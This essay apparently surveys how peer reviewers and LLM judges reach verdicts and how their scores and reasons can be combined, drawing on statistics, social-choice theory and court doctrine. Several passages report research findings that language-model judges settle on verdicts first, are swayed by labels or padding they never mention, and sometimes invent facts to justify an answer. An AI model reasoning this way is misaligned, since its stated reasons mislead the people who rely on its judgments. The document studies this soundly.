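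Tapwal and colleagues tried a stricter procedure. Their judges compared two summaries that were paraphrases of each other, one labeled as a language model's and the other as an older method's. After the judges had chosen, the researchers told them the labels had been swapped, and the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference. But when they had to write notes with quotations from the texts and then score the summaries using only those notes, they changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time.

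Part of that improvement follows from the design, because judges that cannot revise their notes have little room to revise their scores. These judges also correctly called most pairs a tie. But frequent ties can't explain the whole difference, since judges that only considered the four criteria also called most pairs a tie and still changed their answers.

A model may settle on an answer before it writes the reasons for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that when models answered questions, their final answer could often be read from their internal activity before they had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered that activity to push a model toward a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, and sometimes stated true facts from which the answer did not follow. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that an LLM judge commits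 to a verdict during its reasoning and only copies it out at the end. Both findings can be true of one judge, if it settles on an answer early, argues for it and then reports it.

### Which explanation fits people, and which fits models?

The best explanation for why human reviewers give different reasons is that each reports only a sample of a paper's faults. One reviewer reports between a fifth and a third of the known faults, and different reviewers mostly report different ones. Scientists judged most of the human criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study correct, so the points that only one reviewer makes are not usually mistakes. Elsevier's form also showed that reviewers have opinions on topics they leave out of an ordinary review.

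Sampling doesn't fully explain why reviewers give different reasons. Reviewers using Elsevier's form answered the same questions but agreed about the statistics only about half the time, so they also differ about whether a fault is there or how much it matters. Sampling doesn't fully explain the equal scores either. Reviewers agree only modestly about which papers are better, so many scores probably match more because there are few grades to choose from than because of the paper itself. There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers find their reasons after choosing a score, because nobody in these studies changed a detail of a paper and compared the written reasons.

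The experiments give the most support to the explanation that LLM judges choose a score first and find reasons afterwards. Labels changed the verdicts of all six models that Marioriyad and colleagues tested, but the models seldom mentioned the labels in their stated reasons. This evidence is strongest for older or smaller models that gave their verdicts before their reasons. Differences in how judges weigh criteria also matter, at least between judges such as those in *JudgeProfile*.

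The best language models that review whole papers catch most planted errors, so they are less likely than human reviewers to find different faults by chance. When two of these models give the same score, they will often give the same reasons too, though those reasons may not be what produced the score.

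## Does agreement for different reasons make a verdict more credible?

When two reviewers reject a paper for different reasons, the editor has only one report of each fault. If the reviewers worked independently, this is weaker evidence that the paper has any fault than two reports of the same fault would be. But a second report of the same fault adds little if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

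### One fault reported twice, or two faults reported once

Suppose a paper might have two faults, a missing control and a wrong statistical test, each present independently with probability 0.1. A reviewer reports a fault with probability 0.3 if it is present and 0.02 if it is absent. These numbers are illustrative.

If two independent reviewers both report the missing control and neither mentions the test, the calculation is:

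control missing, and both report it = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009

control not missing, but both report it = 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00036

chance that the control is missing = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.00036) = 0.96

There is also about a 5% chance that the test is wrong and both reviewers overlooked it, but including this possibility still leaves the chance of at least one real fault at about 96%.

If one reviewer reports only the missing control and the other reports only the wrong test, each fault has one report in its favor and one reviewer's silence against it:

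fault present, with one report = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021

fault absent, with one report = 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0176

chance that a given fault is real = 0.021 / (0.021 + 0.0176) = 0.54

chance that at least one is real = 1 − (1 − 0.54)² = 0.79

Two AI judges that always give the same verdict provide no more evidence than one. If both report that the control is missing, the chance that they are right is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.018), or about 0.63.

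| Reports | At least one real fault | Both faults real |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers name the same fault | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Independent reviewers name different faults | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Identical judges name the same fault | 0.65 | 0.05 |

(The last row is slightly above 0.63 because the test might also be wrong.)

An editor who knew only that two independent reviewers had each found one fault in a paper would put the chance of a real fault at 0.94. Reading the reviews would raise that chance to 0.96 if they named the same fault and lower it to 0.79 if they named different ones. But different reasons are better evidence that the paper has more than one problem, which matters to an editor deciding whether a single new experiment could fix it.

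Even a little copying makes a shared reason much weaker evidence. If the second judge repeats the first one's report 10% of the time and otherwise works independently, the chance that the control is missing falls from 0.96 to 0.84. At 50% copying, it falls to 0.68. Independent judges would both report a fault that isn't there only once in 2,500 times, so occasional copying accounts for most of the false matches.

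Judges can make the same error without seeing each other's reports if they apply the same mistaken rule. AI judges' votes are often strongly correlated, so three matching AI reviews may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Two human reviews that share a criticism are also weaker evidence if both reviewers asked similar chatbots for the paper's weaknesses.

### When majorities contradict themselves

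In this calculation, one real fault is enough to reject a paper, so a paper has to pass every test to be accepted. That rule can lead a group of reviewers to contradict itself. Suppose three reviewers agree that a paper must be both sound and novel.

| | Sound? | Novel? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

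Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority finds the paper sound, a majority finds it novel, and a majority still rejects it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. In their example, which List and Pettit (2002) repeat in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, one finds only a contract, and one finds only a breach. The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability but loses if they vote on each issue separately.

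List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. They wanted a group's judgments to be complete (it takes a position on every question), consistent (it never accepts both a claim and its denial) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No voting rule can guarantee this while meeting three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of rational individual judgments.
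- Anonymity: it does not matter who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats every question alike, and the group's answer to each depends only on what people think about that question.

The table is enough to prove this for three reviewers. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's decision on a claim depends only on how many reviewers support it. Exactly two reviewers support each of the claims "the paper is sound," "the paper is novel" and "the paper is not both," so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because rejecting the third claim means holding that the paper is both sound and novel, and the group has rejected each of those claims.

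Groups can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can give up anonymity by letting one person, such as an editor, decide. They can give up systematicity by voting on the criteria and deriving the verdict from the results. Or they can hope that discussion brings their views into line. Majority voting avoids the problem if an odd number of reviewers can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle.

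The paradox can arise even when the verdict is unanimous. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different condition, so all three vote no, even though each condition has the support of two employees.

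Whether such a unanimous verdict is credible depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose three reviewers reject a paper, one as unsound, one as unoriginal and one as unclear, and each thinks it meets the other two criteria. If the paper had a 50% chance of meeting each criterion before review, and each reviewer is independently right about each criterion 70% of the time, then it now has a 70% chance of meeting each one and a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of meeting all three. The rejection is probably right, even though each reviewer's reason for it is probably wrong. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, the paper has a 73% chance of meeting all three, so the rejection is probably a mistake.

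The two possibilities are equally likely when accuracy is about 79%. Real reviewers may be less accurate than that. Two independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, but reviewers using Elsevier's form agreed about a paper's statistics only about half the time.

### When disagreements cancel out

Reviewers who name different faults can all be right, but people sometimes agree on a decision only because their reasons contradict each other. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor. Some expect the bridge to sweep away their traditional way of life, which they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity and argues that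 it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win. At exactly 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 to each of them, so both prefer it to no duel. But their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. If each had an even chance, the duel would be worth −2 to both. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, but they do not conclude that it must not take place.

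The same thing could happen in peer review. Suppose one reviewer thinks a surprising paper is correct and wants the journal to publish only correct results. Another thinks it is wrong, but wants the journal to publish provocative errors so that others will refute them. Both recommend acceptance. If they found out whether the paper was correct, one of them would have to change their recommendation, whatever the answer.

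Mongin defines spurious unanimity as any agreement on a preference without agreement on the reasons. That seems too broad, because the argument for dismissing such agreement depends on the reasons pointing in different directions, and a missing control and a lack of novelty both point toward rejection. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a narrower test. They argue that people's tastes cannot be wrong, but that if two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one is mistaken. They therefore require that there be a single set of beliefs that would justify the choice for each person if everyone held it.

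The duel fails this test because each man needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning, and they can't both have one. The surprising paper fails too. The drug trial in the opening example passes, because both reviewers would still reject it if they believed that it had no control and that another laboratory had already published its result. An editor can apply the test by asking whether one description of the paper would lead both reviewers to the same recommendation. If it would, their reasons are compatible, but they may still be false.

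Even people who give the same reason can be wrong together if they have seen different evidence. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Neither sees the other's ball. Both say the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is probably black. An observer can therefore infer that both balls were white, so the total is two, which is even. The two people would conclude the same if they heard each other's answers.

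This is an argument for letting reviewers read each other's reports, since two reviewers may each hold half of the relevant evidence. It is also a problem for Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's proposal to respect unanimity when people agree on the relevant probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that this rule can require society to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

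*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a case closer to two equal scores, in which a panel of experts agrees that an option is worth 100 but holds widely different beliefs about the world. A decision-maker may reasonably doubt the 100, because such different beliefs suggest that the experts don't understand the subject well. The doubt is weaker if the decision-maker already has good grounds to trust the panel. Similarly, when reviewers agree on a score for different reasons, an editor has more cause to doubt it if the reviewers are strangers than if their past judgments have held up.

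### Is there one quality to agree about?

These arguments treat disagreement as a warning sign, but Lee questions whether it should be one in peer review. Researchers who study psychological tests expect people who measure the same thing to get similar results. Some want reviewers' scores to have a reliability of 0.8 or 0.9, close to that of an intelligence test. In the grant programs Lee lists, a single review had a reliability of 0.19 to 0.37, compared with about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test.

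Lee objects that this comparison assumes every submission has one underlying quality that all reviewers are trying to measure. A theorist and a statistician may instead be judging different qualities of the same paper. If both recommend rejection, they have assessed more of it than two statisticians would have.

Reviewers show low agreement even when they score one quality at a time, so judging different qualities can't be the whole explanation. Lee lists reliabilities of 0.17 for originality, 0.23 for research design and 0.12 for significance in studies of grants and journals. Experts may be applying the same criterion differently, but careless reviewing would also produce low reliabilities, and Lee acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the disagreement is reasonable. Disagreement is easiest to defend when a field is divided between rival theories that each have successes and failures.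 Lee is less sure that it can be defended in ordinary periods.

Reasonable disagreement can still make decisions arbitrary for the people being judged. Lee cites a study of the US National Science Foundation in which a new set of reviewers would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions. *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?* cites earlier research suggesting that editors would keep controversial findings out of journals if they insisted on consensus to avoid this problem.

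### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that agreement without fully shared reasons is often a good thing. For example, some people support protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can agree on the law without settling which reason is best. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. It suits judges, who have to decide many cases in little time and keep working together despite deep differences over principle.

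Most of these benefits concern living together rather than finding the truth, but Sunstein also points out that people can know something without having a theory of it. They know, for example, that dropped objects fall and that slavery is wrong. Experienced reviewers may likewise recognize a weak paper more reliably than they can explain what is wrong with it.

Sunstein defends incompletely theorized agreements, in which judges share an outcome and a narrow reason for it, and differ only about the deeper theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he writes that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Peer reviewers, however, tend to agree less as their reasons become more particular. Kim and colleagues found, for instance, that reviewers often criticized the same part of a paper without making the same criticism. Two reviewers have the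 kind of agreement Sunstein defends if they both object to a missing control and differ only about why controls matter, but not if they share only a recommendation to reject.

### How courts handle it

American courts often have to interpret rulings in which the judges agreed on the outcome but not the reasons. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), people convicted of transporting obscene material argued that the jury should have used an older, more lenient definition of obscenity from the *Memoirs* case. An appeals court had disagreed, because no more than three of the nine Supreme Court justices had ever supported that definition at one time. The Supreme Court reversed, explaining that when no single rationale has the support of five justices, the ruling stands for the position of those who agreed with the outcome "on the narrowest grounds."

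In *Memoirs*, three justices had protected any work with some redeeming social value, while two others would have protected even obscene works. The broader position covers every work the narrower one does, so all five justices supported protecting works with some redeeming social value. The rule is much harder to apply when neither reason contains the other, as when one reviewer faults a paper for a missing control and another for a lack of novelty. *Modeling Narrowest Grounds* (Stearns, 2021) finds the Court's statements of the rule inconsistent and confusing.

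The problem arose again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. As Lawfare explains, six justices agreed that the emergency powers law does not cover tariffs, but only three relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize actions of great economic or political importance. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) identifies the three as Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. The outcome binds the government whatever the reasons, but lower courts get much less guidance from three votes on how to apply the doctrine to another law.

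Juries face a similar question about facts. Police found Edward Schad driving a murdered man's Cadillac, and Arizona prosecutors argued that he had either planned the killing or committed it during a robbery, either of which would be first-degree murder. The judge told the jurors that they had to agree on a verdict but didn't require them to agree on which theory was true, and they convicted him. In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Jurors need not agree on how someone committed a crime, though there are limits to what a state can treat as alternative ways of committing the same crime.

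The five justices in the majority did not agree on their reasons either. Four thought the two mental states were similar enough in blame to count as one crime. Justice Scalia rejected that argument and relied on courts' centuries-old practice of combining the two. Justice White objected in dissent that perhaps only six jurors believed each theory, so no majority had agreed on anything except that a killing took place. *Reaching Agreement on When Jurors Must Agree* recounts that the Court ruled for the defense on a related question eight years later, in *Richardson v. United States*.

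Scalia gave two examples that help show where the limit lies. In the first, a woman's burned body is found in a house, and there is ample evidence that the defendant set out to kill her. Scalia wrote that it would be absurd to free him because six jurors think he strangled her and started the fire by accident, while the other six think he left her unconscious and set the fire to kill her. But a court would not allow a single charge that someone had assaulted either one person on Tuesday or another on Wednesday, with six jurors believing each accusation. All twelve jurors in the first case agree that the defendant murdered the woman, whereas half the jury in the assault case may doubt each accusation.

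Two reviewers might both think a trial can't show that a drug works, one because it had no control group and the other because half the patients dropped out. They resemble the jurors in the first case, since they share a finding about the trial and differ about how it failed. If one reviewer rejects the paper for the missing control group and the other for a lack of novelty, they are closer to the second case. An editor can still act on their recommendations, because rejecting a paper doesn't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but only one reviewer supports each objection.

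## How can scores be combined with reasons in view?

Suppose a journal scores papers from 1 to 10 and accepts those that reach 6. Three reviewers read a drug trial and write the following:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Novelty | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Clarity | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Overall | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Points | The sample is small. | The sample is small. Another laboratory has already published this result. | Many patients in the control group also took the drug. |

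B and C give the same overall score for different reasons. Whether the journal accepts the paper depends on how the editor combines the three reviews.

### Using only the scores

The average overall score is 5.7, the median is 5, and two of the three scores are below the acceptance line, so all three simple methods reject the paper. These methods treat differences between reviewers as random errors in judging a single underlying quality, so B's 5 and C's 5 count as two measurements of that quality. The average is also easy to manipulate. If A exaggerated and gave an 8, the average would rise to 6.0 and the journal would accept the paper.

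An editor who knows that some evaluators are more accurate can give them more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, work out the best weights for combining language models' answers. For a choice between two answers, a judge who is right with probability x should get:

weight = ln(x / (1 − x))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If A were right 90% of the time and B and C were each right 70% of the time, A would outvote them by 2.20 to 1.69 and the journal would accept. If all three were equally accurate, a plain majority vote would be best. The proof assumes that judges make their errors independently, which AI judges often don't.

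These weights require knowing how often each judge is right. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates judges' reliability from their scores alone, without any human ratings. The method gives each item a hidden quality and models each judge as follows, where σ converts any number into a probability:

probability of a score of k or higher = σ(α × quality − βₖ)

The number α describes how sharply a judge's scores rise with quality, and the judge's influence on the result grows roughly as α². The thresholds βₖ describe how much quality the judge requires for each grade, so a 5 from a harsh judge can count for as much as a 7 from a lenient one.

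Ahn tested the method on five AI judges. On 1,600 news summaries, the combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.556 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. On 360 dialogue responses, the figures were 0.705 and 0.672. For 30 randomly chosen panels of judges scoring 50 items each, the gain over the plain average was no more than 0.008 on any of three benchmarks. The gain was larger when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much more than others did. A developer can check for this before collecting any human ratings.

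This method can correct for harshness, for use of only a narrow part of the scale, and for judges who score almost at random. It cannot correct an error that most of the judges share, because it estimates each judge's reliability from the scores. A judge who is the only one to notice real faults, as C may be, will look unreliable.

Shared leniency is one such error. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a language model rated 479 of 500 rejected papers above the acceptance line, and averaging in more such ratings would not correct the leniency. The model initially gave most submissions an 8, but when told to be a tougher reviewer, it gave 73% of submissions a 6.

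Another approach keeps each judge's uncertainty when combining scores. One judge may put nearly all its probability on a 4, while another spreads it across 3, 4 and 5. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combined the probabilities that six small models gave to every possible score, with weights that changed from one example to the next. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when the judges had equal weights. The best single judge in each test averaged 0.341. The combination's advantage over that judge could have been due to chance, although a larger set of 16 tests favored the combination.

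The method multiplies probabilities, so one judge can nearly veto a score. If two of three equally weighted judges give a score a probability of 0.6 and the third gives it 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.07, while the ordinary average is 0.40.

### Voting on each criterion

The journal could instead ask whether a majority rates the paper at least 6 on each criterion. A and B find it sound, A and C find it novel, and all three find it clear. The doctrinal paradox arises again, because the paper passes on every criterion even though two of the three reviewers would reject it.

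Voting by criterion suits reviewers who agree on what a paper needs but disagree about whether a particular paper meets those needs. It also gives the authors a clearer explanation than an average does. But C's 3 for soundness is outvoted two to one, even if A and B never looked at who was in the control group. Reviewers can also manipulate the vote. If B wanted the paper rejected and insincerely marked it down for soundness, a majority would find it unsound.

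### Learning one rule from criteria to scores

Reviewers may agree about a paper's qualities but weigh them differently. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, propose learning a single rule from all of a conference's reviews and using it to replace each reviewer's overall score. The rule f turns a review's criterion scores, x, into an overall score. It can take any shape as long as the overall score never falls when the criterion scores rise. The best rule is the one that comes closest to the overall scores, y, that reviewers actually gave, which means minimizing:

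loss = [Σ over reviewers (Σ over their papers |y − f(x)|^p)^(q/p)]^(1/q)

A higher p penalizes a large error on a single paper more heavily, and a higher q does the same for a large total error on a single reviewer. With p = q = 1, the loss is the sum of all the errors.

No one knows the correct scores, so Noothigattu and colleagues chose p and q by asking what a fair method should do:

- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the method gives it that score.
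- Efficiency: if one paper's overall scores, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as good as another's at every position, it does not end up with a lower score.
- Strategyproofness: reviewers cannot bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting them.

They proved that only p = q = 1 satisfies all three conditions. The proof covers a simplified case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers agree on each paper's criterion scores. In that case, minimizing the sum of errors gives each paper the median of its overall scores. A median easily meets the first two conditions. It is also strategyproof, because a reviewer who is already above the median cannot raise it by giving a higher score.

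Noothigattu and colleagues use small examples to show how other values of p and q fail. If q is above 1 and two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the result is 0.5. The first reviewer can report a 2 instead and raise the result to the 1 they wanted. If p is infinite and q is 1, consensus fails. For example, if two reviewers give one paper 0 and 2, and both give another paper 1, the method can give the second paper 0.5.

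The failure of efficiency is more surprising. With p = 2 and q = 1, suppose three reviewers give one paper 0, 1 and 0, and another 0, 0 and 0.5. The first paper has the better set of scores, but its combined score is 0.12, lower than the second paper's 0.15.

They applied the rule to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, an AI conference. It selected 79.2% of the papers that were actually accepted, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have been replaced. The data don't show which list was better. The learned rule also showed what reviewers valued. Technical quality and significance raised the overall score steadily, whereas writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad.

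For the drug trial, suppose the learned rule gives A's criterion scores a 7, B's a 6 and C's a 4, because most reviewers at the journal care more about soundness than novelty. The median rises from 5 to 6 and the journal accepts the paper. The rule has separated B's 5 from C's 5, but it has also moved C's score further from the median, so C's serious objection no longer affects the result.

In *No Agreement Without Loss* (2023), Barceló, Duarte and colleagues question both the choice of the median and the assumption behind the proof. A paper with overall scores of 8, 8, 3 and 8 has the same median as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8, although the second is clearly preferred. They show that no method whose results change smoothly with the scores can be strategyproof while also meeting the consensus condition and always rewarding such a preference. They also point out that when all reviewers give identical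 criterion scores, those scores do not affect the result. The proof therefore supports taking a median of overall scores but has little bearing on learning from criteria.

When reviewers' criterion scores differ, as they do in practice, all three conditions can fail even with p = q = 1, and a tiny change in one score can have a large effect. Suppose one reviewer rates a paper 4.9 for quality and recommends a 3 overall, while two others rate a different paper 5.0 and recommend a 1. The rule can't give a lower score for higher quality, and two reviewers outnumber one, so it changes the 3 to a 1. If the first reviewer had rated quality 5.1, the 3 would have stood. In Barceló and colleagues' example, this change raises the first paper's median from 1 to 3.

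The method's assumption therefore fits AI judges like those in *JudgeProfile*, which differed mainly in their weights, better than it fits human reviewers. A cautious use of the method is to flag unusual reviews for an editor instead of replacing their scores. The organizers of AAAI 2022, another AI conference, used it to identify reviews that weighed the criteria unusually.

### Keeping each evaluator's own standard

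Using one rule to combine all evaluators' scores may erase differences that matter. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores for about 300 product ideas on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The experts often agreed about as much as chance would predict, and sometimes less. They agreed more about which ideas were in the better half.

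The researchers then showed an AI judge up to nine earlier scores and asked it to predict an expert's next one. On most qualities, the judge predicted more accurately when the examples came from that expert than when they came from other experts, so the experts seem to have applied their own standards fairly consistently. When experts agreed more with each other, the judges personalized to them also wrote more similar reasoning. But the model wrote this reasoning, so it is weak evidence that the experts themselves had similar reasons.

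An editor could use personalized judges to see how a trial statistician and a clinician would each probably score the drug trial. The judges would copy those people's mistakes as well as their standards, and the editor would still have to decide whose standard should count.

### Pooling the points

If reviewers differ because each notices only some of a paper's faults, an editor should combine the faults they found rather than their scores. The editor merges duplicate points, checks each one against the paper and counts how many reviewers raised it independently. A single confirmed fault can be enough to reject the paper, however many strengths it has.

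For the drug trial, this leaves three points: the small sample, the earlier publication and the control patients who took the drug. Suppose the editor finds that the earlier study tested a different dose, and that a table in the paper's appendix shows 9 of 20 control patients taking the drug. Then B's main objection fails but C's holds, and the journal should reject the paper. If the table showed that no control patients had taken the drug, both objections would fail and the journal could accept the paper. The same three overall scores are compatible with either decision.

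Counting alone would have put the wrong point first, because two reviewers mentioned the small sample and only one mentioned the control group. Two reviewers' silence is not strong evidence against a fault. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a fault is present in 10% of papers, and that a reviewer reports it 30% of the time when it is present and 2% of the time when it is absent. If one of three reviewers reports it:

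fault present, with one report = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0147

fault absent, with one report = 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0173

chance that the fault is real = 0.0147 / (0.0147 + 0.0173) = 0.46

A majority vote would dismiss an objection that is almost as likely to be right as wrong. Reading one table settles the question.

There is evidence for the parts of this procedure, but not for how well they would work together. Some of the criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study were wrong, so an editor should check each criticism before acting on it. Merging is also error-prone. A reviewer can exploit the procedure by calling a minor fault fatal or listing so many faults that nobody has time to check them. Asking reviewers to say where in the paper each fault appears makes both harder. Points from several copies of one AI model should count as one report.

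### Counting support for steps of reasoning

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, automated the merging and counting for language models that answer questions. Four models each wrote three solutions to a question. Another model split every solution into steps and recorded which steps supported which. The program then merged equivalent steps and gave each one a weight:

weight of a step = share of solutions that state it × average weight of the steps that support it

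A fact that needs no support has a weight equal to the share of solutions that state it. The weight of any other step is the share of solutions that reach it, multiplied by the average weight of the steps that support it. For example, if 8 of 12 solutions reach a conclusion from steps with an average weight of 0.5, its weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or 0.33. If different solutions support a step in different ways, the program uses the best-supported way. It then chooses the answer with the highest weight.

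This produces a tie for the drug trial. One of the three reviewers would accept because the trial is sound and the result is new. Two of the three agree that the trial is sound, and two agree that the result is new, so the weight for acceptance is 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22. Two reviewers would reject, but only one supports each reason for rejecting, so the weight for rejection is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22. The program breaks ties by majority vote, so it would reject.

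Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for majority voting, and used about four times as much text. It helped most on the 5% of questions where the vote was tied, getting 49.4% correct, compared with 40.9% for breaking ties at random. In one tax case, the solutions split six to six, and the wrong answer rested on a miscalculation that appeared in only two of them.

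The method penalizes answers that agree but rest on different reasons, which is a mistake when several good lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. On one logic test, where many explanations can justify the answer "uncertain," it turned nine correct majority answers of "uncertain" into wrong ones and corrected only one wrong answer. Parulekar and colleagues describe a step's support as "corroboration, not verification," and the method can also reward a mistake that several models share.

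Merging the reasoning may mainly help the person who has to decide. Eighteen students used either the merged reasoning or the 12 full solutions to find the central step behind an answer and the step where the answers diverged. They were right 82% of the time with either, but took a median of 3.4 minutes with the merged version and 5.1 minutes with the full solutions.

### Letting someone read everything

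An area chair or journal editor can read the reviews and decide, and so can a language model. *MMReview* (2025) gives a model the role of area chair and tells it to focus on the quality of the reviewers' comments, avoid relying on their scores, and justify its decision with evidence. This approach assumes that the rationales contain information the scores leave out, and that the reader can tell good reasons from bad ones.

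Some evidence suggests that reading reasons is more accurate than counting votes, at least for questions with known answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* that a model that read other models' answers and reasoning was more accurate than a majority vote on the answers. In Parulekar and colleagues' tests, a similar method called Mixture-of-Agents was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 69.0% for voting. It beat voting by about six points on graduate-level science questions but trailed it by about five on stories about where people would look for objects.

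More reviews do not always help such a reader. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a weak adviser could lower accuracy, but also that the most useful adviser was sometimes one that was weak alone. In their artificial example, the answer depends on whether an odd number of three facts are true. The reader knows one fact, and two advisers know one each. Either adviser alone is no better than a coin toss, but with both, the reader is always right. Two other advisers, each right 80% of the time, get the reader to at most 90% accuracy. This supports choosing reviewers who know things the editor does not.

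A model that combines reviews may also be lenient. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found signs of substantial language model use in up to 49% of the area chairs' written decisions at ICLR 2025. Those decisions were more favorable than expected from the papers' average scores, score spread and research area. The models may not have caused this, because area chairs may have decided first and then asked a model to write the explanation, or those who use models may be more lenient anyway.

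Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether a model that reads other judges' verdicts is less easily swayed. They padded the worse of two answers with extra text and checked whether the verdict changed. On one dataset, single judges changed their verdicts in 21% to 28% of cases, and models that read four judges' verdicts before writing their own changed theirs in 23% to 27%. Reading the other verdicts did make two of three models less sensitive to the order of the answers. GPT-4o mini, for instance, kept its verdict after a swap 85% of the time when it read other verdicts, compared with 79% on its own.

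Human readers may also reward length. An editor can test for this as *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) did, by comparing ratings of short reviews with ratings of the same reviews padded with useless text. If length has no effect, the padded version should get the higher rating half the time, with ties broken at random.

### Discussion before the final score

If C shows A and B the table, they may realize they missed something. Discussion works well when evaluators have different evidence. But if the three compromise on a 6, the journal will accept a trial with a fatal flaw, and their agreement will look better than before.

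Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first reviewer to speak sways the result. For 1,544 papers at the ICML 2020 conference, they randomly asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion. The requests worked: openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 on a six-point scale in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the positive group and 25% in the negative group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

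Who speaks first does not seem to matter much, but reviewers may still conform in other ways. Their scores moved closer together in both groups while the average stayed the same, as would happen if people moved toward the middle. They had also read one another's reviews before the discussion. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical care in which discussion made two reviewers agree more with each other but not with other pairs who reviewed the same care. NIH-style grant panels showed a similar pattern.

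Debates between AI judges can make verdicts less stable. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge could then revise it. After one round, every pair of models became more sensitive to the order of the answers, to padding and to being told which answer most people preferred. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were reordered fell from 82% to 72%. Two more rounds of debate did not reverse these effects.

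Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias. Some of the effect may be ordinary randomness, because they encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and their measure counts any changed verdict as inconsistent. The choice of critic also matters, since GPT-4o mini's consistency rose from 79% before the debate to 83% after three rounds with a critic designed to ignore the order of answers.

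Evaluators should therefore record their scores and reasons before any discussion, and give a reason for each later change. Those reasons can help show whether a reviewer lowered a score because they learned something from a table in the paper or because they wanted to match the others.

### What to report, and when to ask someone else

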